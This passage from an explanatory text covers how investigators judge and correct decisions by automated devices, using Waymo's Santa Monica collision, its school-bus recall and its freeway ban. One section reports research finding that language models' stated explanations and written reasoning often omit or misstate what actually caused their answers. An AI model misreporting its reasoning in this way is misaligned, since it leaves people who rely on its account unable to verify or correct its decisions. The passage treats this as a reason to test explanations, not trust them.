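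A quicker method is to compare the action with rules and limits, such as the speed limit, the approved maximum dose or a list of forbidden actions. A breach is strong evidence that a decision was unsound, but not proof, since crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through may be justified. Compliance is weaker evidence that a decision was sound, because rules usually set a minimum and the people who write them cannot foresee every situation.

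Next, the investigator replays the software by feeding the recorded inputs into the same version with the same settings and timing. If the waterworks controller originally proposed 300 g of chlorine an hour but proposes 250 in the replay, the record is missing something, such as a setting that an engineer changed by hand. Some AI models give different outputs on each run because they use random numbers or because parallel processors add figures in a varying order. For these models, the investigator should run the replay many times and report how often each action occurs. A successful replay confirms that the reconstruction is accurate, but not that the decision was sound, since faulty software can repeat the same mistake.

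Simulation can estimate what would have happened if the device had acted differently. Volvo used it this way after the Tempe crash. The main difficulty is predicting how everyone else would have behaved. If the simulated car brakes earlier, the driver behind may or may not brake earlier too. A simulation that keeps other people on their recorded paths, whatever the car does, can make an alternative look better or worse than it would have been.

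Simulation also makes it easy to judge with hindsight, because someone who tries 1,000 alternatives will probably find one that avoids the crash. A fair review compares the actions the device could have chosen at the time, across all the futures that then seemed possible. Swerving left might have saved this pedestrian but hit an oncoming car in most other versions of the scene. Assessors should see these simulations only after their first judgement, because the roulette experiment suggests that they would give lower ratings if they learned that the rejected option would have turned out better.

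Finally, the investigator asks what a competent person would have done. For decisions that take minutes or days, a panel of experts can study the file and answer separately before discussing it. If four out of five agronomists would have given the same dose, it was within normal practice, though a whole profession can share a bad habit. A panel with a week to think sets an unfair standard for a decision made in half a second, so researchers judge emergency braking against a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human.

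### Why an explanation may not give the cause

Some experimental driving systems include AI models that can say in plain English why the system acted, but the reason they give may not be what caused the action.

An AI model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the answer and another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had not used.

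Another Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both papers show that a convincing explanation can leave out the real cause, and that someone who reads only the explanation cannot tell. The percentages do not apply to cars, because both papers tested language models from early 2025 or before on written questions.

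Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, warns that explanations can become "just-so" stories that support a wrong account. He argues that policy should require companies to disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system, and their reasons for considering it adequate, rather than to explain each action. An assessor could ask, for example, how a company chose its cars' speed near schools and which tests supported the choice. The company should have had those reasons before any accident, so it cannot easily adjust them to fit the result.

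An explanation can help an assessor work out what happened in a particular case if the assessor treats it as a claim to test. Suppose the explanation a driving model outputs for slowing is "cyclist ahead". The assessor can remove the cyclist from the recorded data and replay the decision. If the car still slows, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. It may only be incomplete if there was also a red light, because either the cyclist or the light would have been enough to slow the car. Simple controllers avoid much of this difficulty because their software can log the exact rule that triggered the action.

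### How Waymo's reference drivers work

Waymo has built two reference drivers. The older one, NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), mainly models when a human would react. In real traffic, it is often unclear when a danger begins. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) addresses this by timing the reaction from the moment the evidence first contradicts what the driver expected, and by modeling the reaction as surprise building up. A child who runs out from behind a parked car creates that surprise almost at once, while a car that gradually drifts out of its lane may take seconds to do so.

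In Waymo's NIEON model, response time increases linearly with the time the evidence takes to build up. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes fitting the model to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo can decide how strict the comparison is by shifting the whole line up or down, which is similar to choosing a slower or faster part of the population.

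The newer model, called ReD (for Reference Driver), also predicts whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. Waymo (2026) announced it in June with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research behind it. The simulated driver repeats these steps many times:

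1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from how large the car looks and how fast its image is growing. It cannot detect growth below a certain rate, so it notices distant braking late.
2. It predicts several paths that the other car might take. At first, it favours paths that obey traffic norms, such as staying in lane.
3. It checks its current plan against those paths. Likely collisions, harsh braking, leaving the lane and losing speed all count against the plan and add to a running total of surprise.
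4. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan from a limited number of candidates. Otherwise, it continues with the old one.

In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

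Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car entering the driver's lane, and a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third. For the oncoming car, they ran the model 64 times at each of three angles and compared it with 21 or 22 human runs per angle in a driving simulator. People mostly avoided crashing at the steep angle and at the shallow one, where the car only slightly entered their lane, but most crashed at the angle in between. The model crashed at that angle too, in 82% of its runs. It matched typical reaction times well, but at the shallow angle it usually steered at least half a second later than people.

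This is good evidence that the model imitates ordinary drivers in conflicts between cars. But none of the three situations included a pedestrian, and four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo. An ordinary driver also differs from the "careful, competent" one that Waymo wants as its benchmark. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82% to 52%. Somebody has to decide which of these drivers a car should match, and they cannot do so from human data alone.

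### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, on the side away from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The day was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

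The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary account does not give the speed at impact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that this estimate came from the older model, not ReD.

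If Waymo's account is accurate, the car reacted well once the girl came into view. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph has (14 / 6)², or about 5.4, times the energy of one at 6 mph.

However, the size of the car's advantage depends on the reaction time that Waymo chose for the modelled human. If the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's two speeds imply that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. A human who reacted 0.1 seconds faster than the model would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who reacted 0.1 seconds slower at about 16 mph. Even the faster human would have hit her at a higher speed than the car did. An outside investigator should rerun the comparison with several reaction times, which would require the car's recordings as well as the model.

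Waymo's claim is about a human "in this same situation", which presumably means one already driving at 17 mph beside the queue. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which uses NIEON to study reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes between staying out of a conflict and responding once it has begun. Waymo's 14 mph figure covers only the response, and a careful driver might have passed the queue more slowly in the first place.

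A rough calculation shows how much that could have mattered. When a car brakes steadily over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. In Santa Monica, that amount was 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at √253 mph (about 16 mph) or less, and braking equally hard from the same place, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl.

| Approach speed | Speed at impact with the same braking distance |
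|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo car) | 6 mph |
| 15 mph (the limit in the adjacent zone) | No impact |

This is a simplified calculation from rounded speeds, not a finding by Waymo or any investigator. It ignores the shorter distance a slower car covers before its brakes take effect, which would have helped it stop in time. It also assumes the girl would have been in the same place when a slower car arrived, though she might have already crossed or stepped out closer to it. Even so, approaching 1 or 2 mph slower may have prevented the collision, so the approach speed is open to question.

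The speed limit does not settle that question, because a car driving legally at 25 mph would have hit her much harder. The Waymo car's speed of 17 mph near the boundary also does not prove that it had broken the 15 mph limit, because it could have gained 2 mph by accelerating gently after leaving the zone.

It is more useful to ask how the car should have assessed the street. It had just stopped at the school during drop-off time, and NHTSA (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Slowing to 12 mph for 50 m would have added less than three seconds to the trip, and the car had no passenger to delay. An attentive human who approached at 12 mph and began braking where Waymo's modelled driver did would have hit the girl at about 7 mph. A slower approach could therefore have given a human almost the same result as the Waymo car's faster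 reaction.

Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA has also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits. Waymo's engineers made those decisions long before the car turned into the street. The decision to operate near schools at that hour was also made in advance. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides during drop-off and pickup times, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

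On the published evidence, the car's braking looks sound, but its approach speed looks harder to defend. To test whether the speed was reasonable without relying on Waymo's model or on hindsight, investigators could show experienced drivers the car's recording up to the moment before the girl appeared and ask how fast they would drive. They could mix it with recordings from other school streets where nothing happened. If most drivers chose 15 mph or less, that would be strong evidence that the car was going too fast. If most chose 17 mph or more, the collision would look more like bad luck, unless the drivers were not cautious enough near schools.

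### A watering that the controller skipped

Slower decisions are easier to judge. Suppose the hypothetical farm controller skips watering if the forecast gives at least a 60% chance of heavy rain overnight. At 6 pm on Tuesday the forecast gives 80%, so the controller doesn't water the lettuce seedlings. No rain falls, and by Wednesday afternoon many of them have wilted.

An agronomist who does not know that the plants wilted can judge the decision to skip watering from the controller's log, the forecast and a few costs. The forecast gave an 80% chance of rain. Skipping does €30 of damage if the night stays dry, so its expected loss is 0.2 × €30 = €6. Watering costs €4, and rain after watering would also wash away €10 of fertiliser, so its expected loss is €4 + 0.8 × €10 = €12. Skipping was a sound decision because its expected loss was lower, even though the plants wilted.

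The agronomist needs the forecast as it stood at 6 pm. A record of the rain that fell reveals the result, so it should stay out of the file at first. It becomes useful later, for example to check whether the controller had received the forecast for the wrong district.

The weather archive also contains a forecast from 4 am on Wednesday, which put the chance of rain at 10%. The seedlings could have waited for water until 10 am. With that forecast, the expected loss from skipping was 0.9 × €30 = €27, compared with €4 + 0.1 × €10 = €5 for watering. The controller never made this comparison because its manufacturer had set it to check the forecast only once a day. The decision on Tuesday evening was sound, but the manufacturer's choice of a single daily check was much harder to justify, since a second forecast would have cost almost nothing.

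## Reviewing decisions in bulk and changing what the device may do

The fault in the farm controller's forecast schedule was found because seedlings wilted. Most investigations start with damage or a complaint, so they miss unsound decisions that ended well, such as a car crossing a dark but empty junction without checking. To find those decisions and estimate how common they are, somebody has to review decisions that led to no damage or complaint.

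### How many decisions to sample

Suppose one decision in 1,000 is unsound and reviewers pick files at random from a very large log. The chance that a sample of n files contains at least one unsound decision is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 500 files the chance is 39%, so the reviewers will probably find nothing wrong. They need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of including an unsound decision.

| Files in the sample | Chance of including an unsound decision, if 1 in 1,000 is unsound | Highest plausible rate if the sample contains none |
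|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The last column uses the approximation that if reviewers find no errors in n files, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 files with no errors, the rate could still be about 1%. For a controller that waters 120 times a day, that would mean more than one unsound watering daily.

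These figures assume that reviewers recognise every unsound decision they see. If they recognise only 80%, their chance of finding at least one among 500 files drops from 39% to 33%. The files also need to cover the conditions the device works in, because reviewers can learn little about how it behaves in a drought from 3,000 waterings in one wet month. At five minutes a file, 3,000 files take 250 hours, so reviewers may be tempted to check only the files where trouble seems likely.

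### Where to look

Sampling by risk means drawing more decisions from situations where an error could do serious harm. Suppose a robotaxi fleet logs 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 concern stopped school buses, and 20 of those 1,000 are unsound. A random sample of 500 has less than a 10% chance of including any of the 20. If reviewers instead take 250 from the bus decisions and 250 from the rest, their chance of including at least one unsound bus decision is over 99%.

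They then have to correct for the uneven sampling. If they find five unsound bus decisions and nothing else, the raw rate is 5 in 500, or 1%. But each bus file represents only four decisions, so the estimate for the whole log is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. Even with no errors in the 250 files from everywhere else, the error rate there could be as high as about 1.2%, so this method works badly when the designers are wrong about which decisions are risky.

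Near-miss triggers save a decision for review when something suggests that it nearly went wrong, such as hard braking, an intervention by the onboard monitor or an owner reversing the device's action. They can check every decision for a few warning signs, which no human team could do. However, a car that drives steadily past a school bus when it should stop does not brake hard, and its monitor may detect nothing to avoid. Designers also need some triggers that do not depend on the device detecting its own mistake, such as complaints or footage from other people's cameras.

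In a trial run without actuation, often called shadow mode, the device makes decisions but does not carry them out. The chlorine controller at the invented waterworks could propose doses for three months while an operator sets them by hand, and reviewers could study each large disagreement. The controller's mistakes would harm nobody during the trial. However, each sensor reading would reflect the operator's doses, not the controller's, so the trial may not reveal whether the controller would gradually push the dose too high by reacting to its own earlier changes.

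| Method | Suits | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Frequent decisions with small harms, and estimating overall rates | Rare errors, unless the sample is huge |
| Sample weighted by risk | Rare, severe harms in situations the designers can name | Dangers the designers did not expect |
| Near-miss triggers | Rare, severe harms that give some warning | Confident mistakes that leave no trace |
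| Trial run | New versions, and severe harms where the situation arises often enough to test | Effects that build up once the device acts |

A product that can cause both kinds of harm needs year-round review of a small random sample of its decisions, plus a method that targets severe harm. Random sampling is the only one of the four methods that can show reviewers that their ideas about risk were wrong.

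### The school-bus recall

Waymo's problem with school buses is a good test of correction after the fact, because it includes a diagnosis, a fix and a dispute about whether the fix worked. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

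| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which most cars receive in mid-September. |
| 22 September | A car passes a school bus in the first case that Waymo later links to the fault. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars. |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
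| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin. |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. |

Waymo had finished installing the fix three weeks before the recall, so it did not change the software. The recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record, which gave NHTSA something specific to check.

Waymo found the September case through its own monitoring, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the federal investigation. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that most reports came from Austin because school buses there carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone had to see the violation. A lack of reports from a city may therefore only mean that its buses had no cameras. Because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, NHTSA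 thought earlier incidents had probably gone unreported, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

The fault Waymo described may not have been the only one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, but Waymo released the software it blames in late August. If any of the six happened before then, it had a different cause.

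### Did the fix work?

Waymo cars in Austin illegally passed school buses about 1.5 times a week before a software update, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet.

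The later cases are better evidence. CBS News reported at least four violations between the update and late January, a period with roughly seven school weeks. The old rate would have produced 10 or 11 on average, and four or fewer only about 2% of the time. If four is close to the full count, the update probably reduced the violations without ending them. One of the four may have needed a different remedy, because on 12 January the car drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

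NHTSA opened its query because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Claims Journal reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Most incidents can come after a fix that helped if the period after it is longer than the period before. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 25 in the 30 weeks after, 56% would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing marks the total count as confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

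Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If this is right, it is fairly strong evidence that the cars now behave better in Austin, because the old rate would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a penalty, and the September 2025 case led to none. Waymo's reply also concerns driving after March, while NHTSA is asking about a fix from November 2025. That fix could have been inadequate even if later changes solved the problem.

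The query was still open on 20 November 2026. That day, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two further recalls, neither about school buses.

### Fixing thresholds before they are needed

Findings like these should change what the device may do alone. The company should write down in advance which results will stop the device from making a decision alone and what evidence will restore that permission. This is because after an incident, managers who would lose revenue can find reasons to treat it as an exception, while a widely shared video can push them to restrict the device more than the evidence justifies.

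For a frequent decision with small harms, the threshold can be a rate. Suppose the farmer accepts that 1% of waterings will be unsound, and an agronomist reviews 300 of them at random each month. A reasonable rule is to withdraw the controller's permission if eight or more are unsound. A controller with a 1% error rate would reach eight by chance about once in seven years. If its error rate rose to 4%, it would reach eight in about 91% of months.

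The standard for restoring permission should be stricter than the standard for withdrawing it, or the controller will keep gaining and losing permission. The farmer could require a new sample of 300 proposals with no more than three unsound ones. A controller with a 4% error rate would pass only about once in 500 attempts, while one with a 1% rate would pass about two times in three and could be tested again the next month if it failed.

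A rate makes little sense for an action that could kill someone, because waiting for enough cases means risking deaths. After one unsound chemical dose, even if nobody was hurt, every dose should again need the manager's approval. To restore autonomous dosing, the manufacturer should have to identify the cause, show in a replay that the new software handles the recorded case correctly, and complete a trial run. The same applies to a fault that returns after a fix, since the company was already wrong once about having solved it.

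Withdrawing a permission does not have to stop the whole device, because it usually means adding a reviewer or avoiding the situation. After some of its cars drove into standing water, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where they could operate while it developed a remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). Requiring a second remote assistant to agree before a car passes a school bus would be a similar limit and would add little work. If the fleet met 5,000 stopped school buses a week within 40 hours of school traffic, it would meet about two a minute. With two assistants reviewing each one, that would require about four answers a minute, out of an assumed capacity of 210.

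### Freeway driving, withdrawn twice

Waymo's freeway service shows what can happen when a company restores a permission too early. In May 2026, the company paused freeway rides after its cars drove into closed construction zones. Its safety committee kept the restriction in place until engineers could identify and address the causes, according to the recall report (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and started returning to freeways nine days later.

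The problem came back. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of a later filing, lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. If the summary is accurate, a rule that withdrew permission after the first repeat of a recalled fault would have taken the cars off freeways about a month earlier.

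California could act this narrowly because of rules it adopted in April 2026. The rules let the DMV restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A regulator that can only shut down the entire service will hesitate to do so.

In June, Waymo decided for itself when to return. After the second withdrawal, it must show the DMV that its corrections are effective. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The published condition does not set a number of clean encounters or a maximum error rate, so when Waymo has met it is open to argument. Meanwhile, the company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety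 (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. These tests go further than a trial run without actuation because the car acts and its decisions affect what happens next, but a person can take over.

### Checking again after every update

The school-bus fault began with a software update that was not about school buses. The update changed the prediction method, which made a useful existing feature hazardous. Koopman observes that if the failures were new, no one could have predicted them from miles driven with earlier software.

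Installing an update in a few cars first is a sensible precaution, but it detects rare errors slowly. If the faulty release caused 1.5 violations a week across Waymo's whole Austin fleet, a tenth of those cars would have caused about 0.15 a week. Waymo would have needed 20 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

A trial run could be much faster. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses each week. The new software could have run in the background in all the cars while the old version drove, and engineers could have listed every moment when the old version stayed still and the new one would have moved. The recall report does not describe how Waymo tested the August release, so it is unclear whether the company tried this and missed the fault.

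Every past failure should also become a permanent test. Before each update, the company replays the recorded school-bus and construction-zone cases, and it holds the update back if any of them fails. These tests catch only known mistakes, so after an update that affects how the device perceives, predicts or decides, permissions for severe actions should also lapse until the new version completes a trial run. For actions that could cause only small harms, reviewing a larger random sample for the first month is enough. The company should keep the previous version ready to reinstall, although reinstalling it may bring back older faults.

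### When should an operator stand down?

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating at drop-off and pickup times, from 5:20 to 9:30 am and 3 to 7 pm. Only Waymo could stop the cars, and it refused. The district's police chief, quoted in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025), said the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment.

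Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. He also asks whether outsiders should help make that decision, and how anyone can trust that a fault is fixed after earlier fixes have failed. He suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating in the relevant conditions. The points would need adjusting for distance, because one software "driver" covers as many miles in a week as a human might in 150 years (at about 13,000 miles a year).

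Waymo argues that it should keep operating because none of the incidents involved a collision, the update improved matters, and its cars handle school buses better than people do. A reader of Koopman's article argues more broadly that if automated cars prevent many deaths overall, suspending them because of a rare weakness could put more people in human-driven cars and cause more injuries. NPR reports Waymo's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and notes that two independent analyses support the company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

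The comparison around school buses is much less certain. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record there was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo has cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, or about 280 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 violations a week would match that record only if its cars accounted for at least 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses. The company could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many such encounters its Austin cars had.

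The overall safety record is a good reason not to shut down the whole service, but it does little to justify refusing a narrower limit. Waymo could have kept carrying passengers while routing cars away from streets with active bus stops, or put specialists in the cars during school hours, as Koopman suggests. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was empty, so unless it was on its way to pick up a passenger, keeping it parked until 9:30 would not have put anyone into a human-driven car. If Waymo and the district had agreed on a threshold before launch, they would not have had to argue about acceptable risk while the violations continued.

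### Monitoring after release in European law

American regulators rely heavily on this kind of correction because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems before and after release. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) explains how these checks fit together in the Commission's original proposal, and the final Act keeps that basic structure.

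Before the system goes on the market, a conformity assessment checks that its design, testing and documentation meet the Act's requirements. An outside body may have to carry out the assessment for some products, such as medical devices, but many other providers can assess themselves. Post-market monitoring, under Article 72 of the final Act, starts once the system is in use and continues throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data, and use the data to check that the system still complies.

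The assessment can keep a bad product off the market, but it depends on predictions about how the product will behave. Monitoring uses evidence from real decisions, but by then people are already exposed to the risk. If monitoring shows that a system no longer complies, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A substantial modification, which can include a software update, requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment are exempt, which is useful for a controller that keeps learning after sale.

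Mökander and colleagues want stronger safeguards for assessments that providers carry out themselves. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because the provider also collects the data that could show its product to be defective. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but the Act defines such incidents by their consequences, such as death or serious harm to health or property. A chlorine controller could propose a dangerous dose every week without causing a reportable incident if an operator refused it each time. The provider would learn of the problem only if its monitoring plan included those refusals.
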